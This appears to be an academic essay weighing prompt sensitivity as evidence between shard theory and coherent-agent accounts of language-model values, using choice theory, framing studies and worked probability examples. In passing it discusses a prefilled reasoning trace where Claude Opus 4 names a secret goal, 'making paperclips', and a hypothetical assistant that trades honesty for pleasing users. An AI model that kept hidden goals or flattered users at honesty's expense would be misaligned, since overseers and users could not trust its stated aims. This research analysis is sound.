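# Prompt sensitivity as evidence between shard theory and coherent-agent accounts of language models

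## The rival accounts and the inference from prompt sensitivity

Prompt sensitivity is any change in a language model's answers caused by a change in the text around or within the question. Researchers have found it in multiple-choice tests, opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. It bears on a dispute about what language models value, if they value anything. Coherent-agent accounts predict a single stable set of preferences, while shard theory predicts a collection of values that come into play in different situations.

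*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) gave ten models the same moral dilemmas in many wordings. One wording asked whether the model approved of a course of action, and another asked whether it opposed it. Anyone with a settled view who says yes to one question should say no to the other. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering without reasoning first, mostly said no to both. Its average score was −0.91, on a scale where 0 means no overall bias towards yes or no and −1 means always saying no.

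This result has several possible explanations. The model may have no view of the dilemmas, or it may have a view that the yes-or-no format distorts. The two verbs may also activate different values for the same story, which is roughly what we would expect if a trained network has many values and its input determines which are active.

### Shard theory

Shard theory, which began as a theory of people, develops that last idea most fully. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short account from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the central claim that human values are contextually activated influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement events. In reinforcement, a reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led up to it. When a baby tastes juice, the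 sugar sets off reward circuitry in the brain, and learning strengthens the computations that had just steered the baby to the juice. When a similar bottle comes into view later, those computations become active again and the baby reaches for it. Pope and Turner call these computations a juice-shard. In general, a shard is a learned computation, shaped by past reinforcement, that influences decisions only in some contexts.

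"Context" here means the inputs that reach the circuit, not the situation outside it. The Alignment Forum's reference page *Shard Theory*, which applies the definition to artificial networks as well as brains, says that reinforced shards trigger again on similar "cognitive inputs". If a bottle of juice is behind a baby's back, nothing about juice reaches the baby's juice-shard, even though there is juice in the room. A memory of juice could activate the shard in a room that has none.

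Two wordings of the same dilemma give a language model different inputs, even though they describe the same situation. Shard theory therefore allows for framing effects, where a model's choice changes between two logically equivalent descriptions of the same options. It also allows for their absence, because the same shards will fire if both wordings have produced the same internal activity by the time the signal reaches the relevant circuit.

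In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, who was sympathetic to the shard theory programme but not part of it, broke it down into nine theses, the first three of which bear on context. The basic thesis is that an agent is best understood as made up of shards. In Chan's version of the baby example, the baby has one shard for juice, one for toys and one for interacting with adults, and it switches back and forth between an interesting adult and a bottle. This looks irrational to an observer who assumes that the baby has one goal. The shards need not be rational agents themselves, and some may be inactive nearly all the time.

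Chan's next thesis is that shards mostly attach to concepts in the agent's model of the world and seldom to raw sensation. The juice-shard, for example, concerns juice rather than a particular pattern of light. Applied to language models, this suggests that a shard should respond more to what a sentence is about than to its exact words. The thesis therefore counts against some of the evidence that people might want to cite. A model that leans towards the word "no" whatever the question is not showing the kind of context-dependence that the theory chiefly describes.

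The remaining thesis is that shards influence action by making "bids" to a planner, the part of the system that assembles courses of action, rather than by voting on actions directly. Reinforcement learning strengthens the bids that have led to favoured plans in the past. If recalling the taste of juice has tended to end in juice, the juice-shard comes to prompt that recollection at the right moments. Chan found no specific claim about what form a bid takes, how much weight each shard has or how the planner adds the bids up, and no precise definition of a shard or procedure for finding one in a given network. The theory therefore allows answers to change with the prompt but does not predict by how much, or for which prompts.

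In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope connected people to language models by comparing how they learn. Brains learn mostly by predicting sensory input, with reward directing the result, while language models learn mostly by predicting text, with a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning on top. Pope also defined values broadly, to include both how someone ranks plans and the bias in which plans come to mind. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that what comes to mind also depends on habit and on what is easy, which are not values in the sense that matters for AI safety. Pope answered that the distinction is partly social, and that values tend to be the inclinations people endorse in themselves and in each other. It is hard to say which of a language model's inclinations would count as values by that test.

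On the contextual-values account, a model has several values, and context determines which are active. Shard theory is the main example of this account, but it also includes a claim about where the values came from. Someone can accept the wider account without accepting that claim.

### The coherent-agent account

On the coherent-agent account, a model's choices come from a single ranking of outcomes that stays the same across situations. If the ranking is orderly enough, a utility function can represent it by assigning higher numbers to preferred outcomes. In a 2023 online discussion, Turner described the mechanism this view suggests as a fairly crisp search procedure that optimises a "fixed-across-situations objective function".

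A coherent agent can act differently in different situations. It may carry an umbrella on wet days and leave it at home on dry ones, because it cares about staying dry and the weather changes how to do that. But its choice should not depend on whether the forecast expresses the same odds as a 70% chance of rain or a 30% chance of none.

Turner distinguished this from the weaker claim that a system acts on the consequences it models, and wrote that shard agents can be very consequentialist in that weaker sense. A coding assistant might work out which edit will make the tests pass in one setting, and which reply will please the user in another. It plans in both settings, but if nothing in the system fixes how much a passing test is worth relative to a pleased user, no single objective covers both. Evidence that a model plans, even very well, therefore does not support the coherent-agent account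 over shard theory. The two accounts differ over whether the model's goal stays the same across settings. If strategic shards eventually take control of the rest, as another of Chan's theses holds, even that difference would be harder to see in a mature system.

### Other reasons for an answer to change

Noisy elicitation is the claim that answers vary because the measurement adds error to a stable preference. The error may be random or a systematic bias, such as favouring whichever option comes last. Scoring can also add error after the model has answered. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier benchmark studies to rigid scoring methods, and reports far less when a second language model judges the answers.

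Another defence of stable preferences is that the same preferences can produce different answers when the wording or the task gives the model relevant information. People rate ground beef higher when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". One explanation that Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss is that people infer from "75% lean" that beef is usually less lean than this, and from "25% fat" that it is usually less fatty.

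The pattern-matching account explains a model's answers without attributing values to it. On this account, answers follow associations in the training text, so a model completes a question about approving the way such questions usually continue, and does the same for a question about opposing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, mention a perspective of this sort, on which assistants "narrowly pattern-match" what users type to training data, but argue for a different one.

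Marks and colleagues give a recent statement of the persona account, the view that context selects which character the model plays and that the values belong to the character. A model that learns to predict novels, speeches and forum threads has to learn to simulate the people in them, and later training refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

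A few words of context can greatly change what a model says. In one example, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, stopping mid-sentence just before it named a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips", the stock goal of a rogue AI in thought experiments and stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that later training encouraged that goal. They think the model picked a plausible secret for an AI character to have.

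Some of these explanations are compatible with one another. A coherent agent could give different answers because elicitation is noisy or because the context gives it information. A persona may be coherent, or it may be as divided as the baby in Chan's example. Only the pattern-matching account rules out values altogether.

A single experiment can fit all of these accounts. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models a voting game in two wordings. In the first, anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if less than half of the voters choose B. In the second, if more than half choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than half choose B, everyone survives. The outcomes are the same except in an exact tie, which the second wording leaves out. Yet the models chose B in 4.3% of trials under the first wording and 68.8%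 under the second. The three Mistral models chose B in 0 of 60 trials under the first and 60 of 60 under the second.

A shard theorist can say that the first wording activates something like self-preservation and the second something like concern for the group. A defender of noisy elicitation can point out that the second wording puts "everyone will survive" right beside option B, and that a crude bias towards whichever option appears nearest to good news would be enough to explain the switch. The context-as-information account also explains the switch surprisingly well. The best vote depends on how other people vote, and B is safe if enough of them choose it. If they are all reading the same text, a wording that emphasizes everyone surviving is a reason to expect more votes for B, so a voter with entirely fixed preferences could switch to B.

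On the persona account, the first text leads the model to act as a wary lone player and the second as a public-spirited one. Wang and Zhang lean towards the training text as the cause, and suggest that such biases can arise from it without explicit reinforcement in survival situations. If they are right, part of the effect lacks the reinforcement history that defines a shard, unless learning to predict text counts as reinforcement. But they say that their study is observational and cannot settle the cause, and the two percentages do not show which reading is correct.

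### Turner's remark about GPT-4

The 2023 discussion in which Turner described the fixed objective was about a small maze-solving network, but it turned to larger systems. Another participant predicted that a consequentialist view would begin to predict behaviour more accurately than the shard view once systems reached human-level capabilities, or even earlier. Turner disagreed and was willing to bet on it. Turner thought that even GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, fitted the consequentialist view poorly, and that one could predict it well by modelling it as having shards. Turner also thought the shard view worked better for humans.

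Turner made this comment in a thread about a model that is now several generations old, without listing the behaviours in question. The comment may have rested on more than changing answers, but it is a useful example of a conclusion that prompt sensitivity seems to support almost by itself. On this reasoning, a system with one goal would not behave differently under different prompts, so a model that does has many goals, and the prompt selects among them.

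The middle step of the inference is weak. A system with one goal would also change its answers when the prompt was reworded if the answer format added a bias, or if the wording carried information about how best to reach the goal. Whether shard theory predicts a model's behavior better also depends on which account it is compared with. Nearly any theory that permits variation will predict better than one that assumes a single objective, no measurement error and complete indifference to phrasing. A coherent-agent account that includes an ordinary amount of error is much harder to improve on, and prompt sensitivity alone barely distinguishes it from shard theory.

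### How much the observation can move anyone

To put a number on "barely", one can ask how probable the observation is under each account. The likelihood ratio is the probability under one account divided by the probability under the other:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{sensitivity} \mid \text{contextual values})}{P(\text{sensitivity} \mid \text{coherent agent})}$$

A likelihood ratio near 1 gives little reason to prefer either account. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a model showing some prompt sensitivity in a batch of tests is 0.95 under the contextual-values account and 0.90 under the coherent-agent account with its allowance for error and informative wording. The ratio is then 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and someone who started at even odds would move from 50% to a little over 51% in favour of the contextual-values account.

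With the same figures, finding no sensitivity would be more informative than finding some. The probability of finding none is 0.05 if the model has contextual values and 0.10 if it is a coherent agent, which gives a ratio of 0.5, or two to one in favour of the coherent agent. It would take about 43 independent observations of sensitivity, each with a ratio of 1.06, to reach ten to one in favour of contextual values, and findings about models with similar training on similar texts are far from independent.

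Is 0.90 too generous to the coherent agent? Huang's study gives some reason to think not. Huang describes a model's answer to a forced choice, a question that makes it pick one of two stated outcomes, with three numbers: its stance on the dilemma θ, which runs from −1 to 1, an offset m that comes from the form of the question, and a width s that says how sharply the answer switches as the stance crosses zero. The probability of endorsing the course of action under the two forms is

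$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Take a mild stance of 0.1, an offset of 0.4 and a width of 0.2. The model endorses the action 92% of the time under one form and 18% under the other, though its stance has not moved at all. With a firm stance of 0.9 the figures are over 99% and 92%, and the effect has nearly gone. An agent with perfectly stable preferences will therefore look very sensitive to wording on close questions and quite steady on easy ones.

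Huang also measured the stance by asking for ratings on numerical scales, in 24 different forms, instead of yes-or-no answers. The spread across equivalent forms was between 0.10 and 0.21, while the bias in yes-or-no answers reached 0.9. When the models stated their decisions in their own words and a second model classified them, the results agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

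The −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 combines a pull of 0.70 towards the word "no" and a pull of 0.21 towards the option printed last. Huang found no clear preference for rejecting the proposals themselves. On this reading, the pair of answers is very weak evidence about the model's values, whether it has one set or many. Huang used twenty familiar dilemmas and never changed their stories, so the result supports noisy elicitation when the form of a question changes. It leaves open what happens when the task around the question changes.

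The 0.95 is also somewhat doubtful, because sensitivity is common but not universal. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Conversational models changed their choices depending on the order of the options and on whether outcomes were worded as gains or losses. Models trained in mathematical reasoning were largely insensitive to both.

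Other recent studies find plenty of framing effects. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), which covers seven models, stating the same probability as a loss instead of a gain changed the recommendation in 2,153 of 6,644 sets of prompts, about a third. Most of these changes were single steps, from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no, as one would expect if the wording nudges judgments already near a boundary. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that could open information cards before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. The wording still swayed them in 10 of the 18 combinations of model and card allowance, and the effect was small enough to dismiss in only 2.

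The insensitive models in Ge and colleagues' study are some evidence for coherence, but weaker than the two-to-one ratio calculated earlier. The study used only three pairs of gambles, and mathematical training teaches a model to work out the expected payoff however the question is phrased. A model could therefore answer these questions consistently without having stable values about anything else.

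Prompt sensitivity counts heavily against the hypothesis that a model is an error-free chooser whose answers never depend on wording. Sensitivity has zero probability under that hypothesis, so a single genuine case refutes it. Ge and colleagues use such an agent as a benchmark, an imaginary *economicus* that always takes the higher expected payoff. The reasoning models they tested come close to it on gambles, but a model that matched it on every subject could not produce results like Huang's or Wang and Zhang's.

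Even this refutation applies more narrowly than it appears to. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that description invariance, the rule that equivalent descriptions should get equivalent choices, rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that the descriptions carry the same information, which is the assumption at issue in the voting game and ground beef examples. The second is that the chooser's preferences are complete, so that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having a precise figure in mind. If they buy it at $15 under one description and decline under another, neither choice goes against their values.

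McKenzie and colleagues attribute some incomplete preferences to conflict rather than vagueness. In their example, Sartre's student is torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying home with his mother. He holds two values and has no principle for deciding between them. A description that brings one of them to mind might determine his choice. Of the ways the error-free chooser can fail, this is the closest to what shard theory describes.

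## What choice data can rule out: results from choice theory

Sartre's student has two values and no principle for ranking them. Explanations of this kind can fit any record of choices if the theorist may add as many values as needed and decide afterwards which one was active. A theorist who believes in a single ranking can also fit any record, by broadening what the ranking covers or allowing the chooser enough mistakes. Economists and computer scientists have proved versions of both claims, and their proofs help show what each account must assume before choices can count against it.

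### Fitting choices with several rankings

Suppose a language model advises a town on where to send a donation. It picks the hospital over the library, the library over the park, and the park over the hospital. When offered all three, it picks the hospital. No single ranking produces these answers, because the pairwise choices form a cycle.

Two rankings can produce these answers. One puts the hospital first, the library second and the park third, and it accounts for three of the answers. The other reverses that order and accounts for the choice of the park over the hospital. A shard theorist might add that a concern for health was active in most of the questions and that a liking for green space determined the answer to one.

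Whatever the model had answered, some pair of rankings would have fit. Three of the questions have two possible answers each and the fourth has three, so there are 24 possible sets of answers. A single ranking can produce only 6 of them.

*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) proves the general result for a chooser who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from N options. A single ranking explains the picks if and only if the chooser's pick from any menu stays the same after removing other options from that menu. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives. For choosers who violate it, the paper allows several rankings and requires only that each pick come top of its menu in at least one of them.

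N rankings are always enough, because each option can have a ranking that puts it first. Kalai and colleagues show that N − 1 are enough. Their construction starts with an option b that the chooser does not pick from the full menu, and gives every other option a ranking that puts that option first and b second. Any pick other than b is then at the top of its own ranking. If the chooser picks b from some menu, that menu must lack at least one option, and the missing option's ranking places b above everything else on the menu. The two rankings in the donation example come from this construction, with the library as b.

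Since an explanation of this kind always exists, finding one doesn't show that a chooser has several values. Kalai and colleagues therefore judge such explanations by how few rankings they use. A single ranking is ordinary rational choice, and each added ranking makes the explanation less meaningful. They also proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. By their formula, that share is below 0.2% with 20 options. If two rankings explained all of a chooser's picks from every combination of 20 options, that would be a significant finding.

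In forced choices between two outcomes, any ranking and its exact reverse can together fit every possible record of answers, for any number of outcomes and wordings, because one ranking favours the first outcome in each pair and the other favours the second. The number of value sets therefore matters only together with a rule for when each is active.

Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about an example from Luce and Raiffa. A diner picks chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but picks steak when it also offers frog's legs. Two rankings can explain these choices, and they say this explanation is appealing partly because it is easy to state when each ranking applies. One is for menus with frog's legs and the other is for menus without.

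The number of rankings needed to explain someone's choices can also be a poor guide to how many values they have. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine on the list has one ranking of wines by price and one habit. But if every pick has to be at the top of some ranking, explaining their choices takes log₂N rankings for N wines, or 4 for a list of 16. Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate from a left-to-right line-up takes far more, over 40 with 100 possible candidates.

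Kalai and colleagues suggest that two fixed, opposing considerations, weighed again in each choice, might explain the voter better. Their method assumes that a single ranking determines each choice, but more than one shard may influence a choice. If shards bid on the same plan, as Chan describes, a model with two shards could make choices that seem to require dozens of rankings.

A chooser described as having two values can also follow a single ranking, as Kalai and colleagues show with a chooser who has moral and selfish aims. Their example carries over to an assistant that is as honest as possible whenever it can meet some minimum standard of honesty, and otherwise tries to please the user. Its two values seem to switch on and off, but one ranking covers all its choices: options that meet the standard beat those that don't, honesty orders the first group, and pleasantness orders the second.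 If the assistant is instead honest unless the most honest option would displease the user too much, a single ranking will typically fail, because adding an option to the menu can change which of the older options wins.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, modelled a chooser as several selves, each with its own utility function, and a procedure that combines those utilities into a decision. They found that even a fully specified procedure typically has no testable implications unless the researcher restricts the number of selves. They measure a chooser's inconsistency by counting violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and more violations may take more selves to explain. The working paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), shows that for procedures that ignore the scale of the utilities, five selves per violation are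 generically enough, so a record with four violations would need at most twenty.

Ambrus and Rozen's result is awkward for shard theory. Chan found no specific claim in the theory about how a planner adds up bids, and a natural response would be to supply one. The result suggests that doing so would not make the theory testable from choices as long as the number of shards is left open.

The idea of constructed preferences in behavioural economics closely resembles shard theory. On this view, people weigh the relevant considerations when they have to choose, with weights that can depend on the context, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. Proponents of shard theory accept the likeness. Proponents of both views give up the search for a hidden true utility function and look for a general reason why context matters instead of a separate explanation for each bias.

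Shard theory's proponents say it differs in trying to predict which neural circuits form from given starting conditions and rewards. If it succeeded, it would explain where context-dependent preferences come from. It would also be easier to refute, because a known training history would constrain weights that could otherwise vary with context to fit almost any choices.

### Fitting choices with one ranking

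A defender of the coherent-agent account can object that the donation example describes the outcomes in too little detail. Giving to the park when the only alternative was the hospital might be a different outcome from giving to the park when the only alternative was the library. If each outcome's description includes the menu, no outcome appears in two questions, and the model's choices no longer form a circle.

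The method is general. Let x be an option and k the context, including the menu, the wording and the task. Then define

$$u(x,k) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model chooses } x \text{ in context } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This utility function never changes, and the model maximises it in every context. In Wang and Zhang's voting game, choosing B under the first wording and choosing B under the second count as different outcomes, so the Mistral models' complete switch is consistent with maximising this function, as a table of random answers would be.

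Kalai and colleagues note that their method can be interpreted this way. A chooser with several rankings sorts menus into groups and applies one ranking to each group. If the description of the options includes the menu's group, as it might include a fact about the state of the world, the chooser is rational again. A shard theorist has the context select the ranking, while a coherent-agent theorist makes the context part of what is ranked. Without further restrictions, the two accounts fit the same choices and differ only in notation.

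Some redescriptions are reasonable. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a guest at a tea party always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the guest cares about not looking greedy, the slices differ in more than size, and Kalai and colleagues agree that the description should include this difference. This redescription also implies that the guest should hold back with sandwiches and take the largest slice when nobody is watching. The function u(x,k) has no such implications, because its value in one context does not limit its value in another.

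This is relevant to a well-known argument that capable AI systems must end up with a single utility function. Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent either maximises expected utility or is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument implies that contextual values would be temporary, since a sufficiently advanced system would avoid dominated strategies.

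Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argued that none of the theorems usually cited has this content. The best known is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent likes at least one as much as the other.
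- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, mixing both with the same chance of Z leaves that preference in place.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem does not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do, since they concern sets of bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict an agent's probabilities rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated policies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

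Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it holds an extra dollar. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one cannot be represented as maximising expected utility.

The standard argument against gaps is a money pump. Suppose the agent can keep the egg and the dollar, or give them up for a later choice between the album and the egg alone. It may give them up, since it does not prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. It may then take the egg alone, since it does not prefer the album to the egg either. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned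 down. Under this rule, it takes the album at the second step, which violates none of its preferences. This defence assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which trades are coming and that it can reason backwards from them.

Some readers thought Thornley overstated the case, because the theorems plainly bear on coherence, and because it seemed reasonable to expect a capable agent to have complete preferences. Another objection was that the rule looks arbitrary at the second step, since the egg and the dollar are no longer available by then and it is unclear why they should count against choosing the egg alone. Thornley replied that the question is how advanced systems will behave, not what rationality demands of them.

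Another reply is that it is unclear what separates an agent that follows this rule from one that has come to prefer the album to the egg alone. An observer who sees only the trades in this example could not tell them apart. Thornley has shown that a system can have contextual or incomplete values without being exploitable, but such a system may also look more coherent than it is.

Two defences of coherence arguments claim less than the slogan does. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended them against Rohin Shah and others as a source of pressure towards goal-directedness. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), by John Wentworth, uses a world in which each action fully determines the next state, and considers values over the state at some final time. Valuing only the final state rules out the trick with u(x,k), because two prompts that lead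 to the same final state lead to the same outcome, unless the wording leaves a trace in that state.

Once a researcher has settled what the outcomes are, theorems of this kind provide exact tests. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes applying these tests to language models. One test, based on a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, has the model divide a budget among goods at various prices. If the model buys one basket when it could have afforded another, it reveals that it ranks the first at least as high as the second. If it later buys the second basket when the first would have cost strictly less, the two purchases conflict. Afriat proved that a utility function that always increases with the amount of goods can explain all the purchases if and only if no chain of them conflicts in this way.

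Andrews points out that passing such a test does not identify the utility function, since many different ones fit the same purchases. To decide which answers belong to the same chooser, Andrews proposes giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and testing consistency within that role, because it is unclear whether answers given in different roles should agree. Within a batch, a change of answer between paraphrases counts as a violation. This rule, set before anyone sees the answers, lets the model's values vary with the role but not with the wording.

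### Separating preferences from mistakes

Even with the outcomes settled, a coherent agent can make mistakes, and an observer has to decide which choices those are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed how little behaviour alone can contribute to this decision. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which encodes what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all its biases and limitations. The planner and the reward together produce the agent's policy π, a full account of what it does in every situation:

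$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees π and wants to recover R. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. They prove it by choosing a planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

They then describe three extreme ways to divide any policy into wants and a planner, and all three apply to the model that advises on donations. The model may want nothing and have a planner that gives the same answers anyway, which is close to the pattern-matching account. It may want to give exactly the answers it gives and pursue this flawlessly. This want is the utility function u(x,k) again. Or it may want to avoid giving those answers and have a planner that always does the worst thing by that standard.

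More observations would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. They find that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, favours the wrong candidates. Any pair that fits the policy contains enough information to reproduce it, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The extreme pairs need little information beyond the policy, so they are among the simplest. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a sensible reward function from its opposite, because reversing both the reward and the planner adds only a few symbols to the program and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

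The division that people would recognise as correct is probably longer, because it has to record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the person's preferences would have to include that difference. The claim that this division is longer is a conjecture. The rest of the argument assumes a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, though it would be strange to pick one in which they are not.

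The result affects any attempt to put numbers on the dispute. The probability of a policy given a reward function is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each kind of planner. The figure of 0.90 used earlier for the chance that a coherent agent shows prompt sensitivity contains an assumption of exactly this sort, about how often and in what ways such an agent goes wrong. Choices alone cannot justify it. Random error around a stable preference is one possible assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann regard it as too strong for people, whose errors are often systematic.

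In their setting, the observer knows the entire policy and has nothing left to predict. Researchers studying language models have seen a model answer only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they can test rival accounts on the rest. This rules out u(x,k), which gives no prediction for a context until the model has answered. It doesn't rule out the reversed pair, in which the model wants the opposite of what it seems to want and always fails to get it, because that pair makes the same predictions as the original. But the reversed pair also gives the model the same number of value sets as the original. New prompts may therefore be more useful for finding out how many value sets a model has than for finding out what it ultimately wants.

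Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that inferring preferences is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

### When a change of wording is a reason to change the answer

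One such assumption is description invariance, which requires the same choice under equivalent descriptions. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, argued that this rule applies to logically equivalent descriptions only if they are also information equivalent, meaning that the listener can draw no relevant inference from the speaker's choice between them.

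In a later chapter, *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that two equivalent statements can support different inferences, because a listener also learns which one the speaker chose to make. "The speaker said the glass is half empty" is not equivalent to "the speaker said the glass is half full". If speakers use the first description more often when some condition holds, hearing it makes that condition more probable.

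In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white side, and others had a die with one black side and five white. Sher and McKenzie had secretly weighted the dice, so the results did not always match the proportions of black and white sides. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those with one black side reported that the die came up black three times out of six, compared with only 36% of those with five black sides. People tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than they would expect from the die's sides.

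A listener can make use of this. Suppose the listener has not seen the die, thinks either kind equally likely, and hears that black came up three times out of six. The probability that the die has only one black side is then

$$\frac{0.83}{0.83 + 0.36} \approx 0.70$$

If the speaker mentions white instead, and we assume that everyone who did not mention black mentioned white, the probability is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or about 0.21. The two reports describe the same six rolls, but a rational listener betting on which die the speaker had would choose a different die after each.

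People also pick up such information without noticing. In another experiment, participants had a full glass and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then set out either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup". They chose the glass that had started out full more often when asked for a half-empty cup. Follow-up questions showed that they did not know the experiment was about wording.

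For ratings of a single item, such as ground beef or a medical treatment, Sher and McKenzie think information of this kind justifies the usual direction of the effect. A treatment described by its mortality rate probably has a higher mortality rate than is typical. They are much less sure about choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one preliminary study, participants read full descriptions of two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people, one certain to save 200 and the other with a one-third chance of saving everyone. They then described both to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the safe programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. Describing the safe programme in terms of lives saved therefore mildly recommends it. But participants mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved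 and deaths, which standard framing experiments do not do. Sher and McKenzie say they do not know how far such information explains the results of those experiments.

Leong (2017) sets out two other explanations of framing, in which the wording influences people in a less rational way. The first is that "lean" has pleasant associations. The second, query theory, is that someone who reads "lean" looks first for reasons in favour of the beef, and finds more of them because they looked for them first. Query theory is quite close to Pope's broad definition of values, which includes the bias in what comes to mind.

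A language model has read a vast amount of text by people who had to choose between such descriptions, so it could well have learned what their choices convey. Context as information is therefore a serious explanation for models, but it does not justify a reversal of any size. If a model uses the wording as a clue, better clues should reduce the wording's influence. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, the gap between wordings shrank in most models that could read information cards, but two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points. The cards may not have replaced whatever the wording conveyed, such as the writer's opinion. Someone who defends these models as coherent should be able to say what the wording conveyed and roughly how much it should have changed their choices.

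### Restrictions that make the accounts testable

A small example shows how much the restrictions matter. Four outcomes form six pairs. If we ask a model about every pair in two wordings, there are 4,096 possible records of its twelve answers. The table shows how many of these records each version of the accounts can fit.

| Version of the account | Records it can fit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One ranking, no errors | 24 | 0.6% |
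| One ranking, at most one error | 240 | 5.9% |
| Two rankings, one for each wording, no errors | 576 | 14.1% |
| Two rankings, either of which may govern any question | 4,096 | 100% |
| One ranking, any number of errors | 4,096 | 100% |
| One ranking of outcomes that include the wording and the pair on offer | 4,096 | 100% |

No record of choices can rule out the last three versions. The second and third can be ruled out, and they mostly fit different records, with only 96 fitting both. In 24 of these, the two wordings give identical answers. In the other 72, the answers differ only on one pair of outcomes adjacent in the ranking, and such mild prompt sensitivity does not help decide which account is right.

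Another 480 records fit two rankings but not one ranking with a single error. In these, the model's answers under each wording form a ranking, and the two rankings differ on at least two pairs. The remaining 144 of the 240 fit one ranking with a single error but not two rankings, because one answer breaks the order within a wording. To separate the accounts, a researcher has to check whether the answers within each context are consistent with each other, as well as how often they change between contexts.

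The third version is testable because the wording alone determines which ranking is active. Limiting the number of value sets is not enough, since the fourth version in the table also has only two. Researchers have to set the rule before seeing the answers, because anyone who sorts the twelve questions into two groups afterward can always find a grouping that fits.

Shard theory might get such rules from its claim that shards activate on inputs like those that preceded past rewards. With a good enough record of a model's training, one could try to predict which prompts will activate which values. The persona account would need a similar rule for which character a prompt brings out.

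The coherent-agent account needs a limit on error, but that limit can restrict the kind of error instead of the amount. A bias towards the word "no", or towards the last option on the list, can affect many answers and still be easy to test, because it should shift answers in the same direction whatever the question is about. Huang's offset m is a bias of this kind, so a researcher can estimate it on some dilemmas and check it on others.

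## Rewording experiments and the noisy-agent explanation

The simplest constraint on a coherent agent's errors is that they are random. The agent has one stable preference, and each answer is that preference plus noise that favours neither option. This describes the last step in producing a language model's answer fairly literally, so it is a good starting point for judging rewording experiments.

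### A fixed score plus random error

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a rule named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}$$

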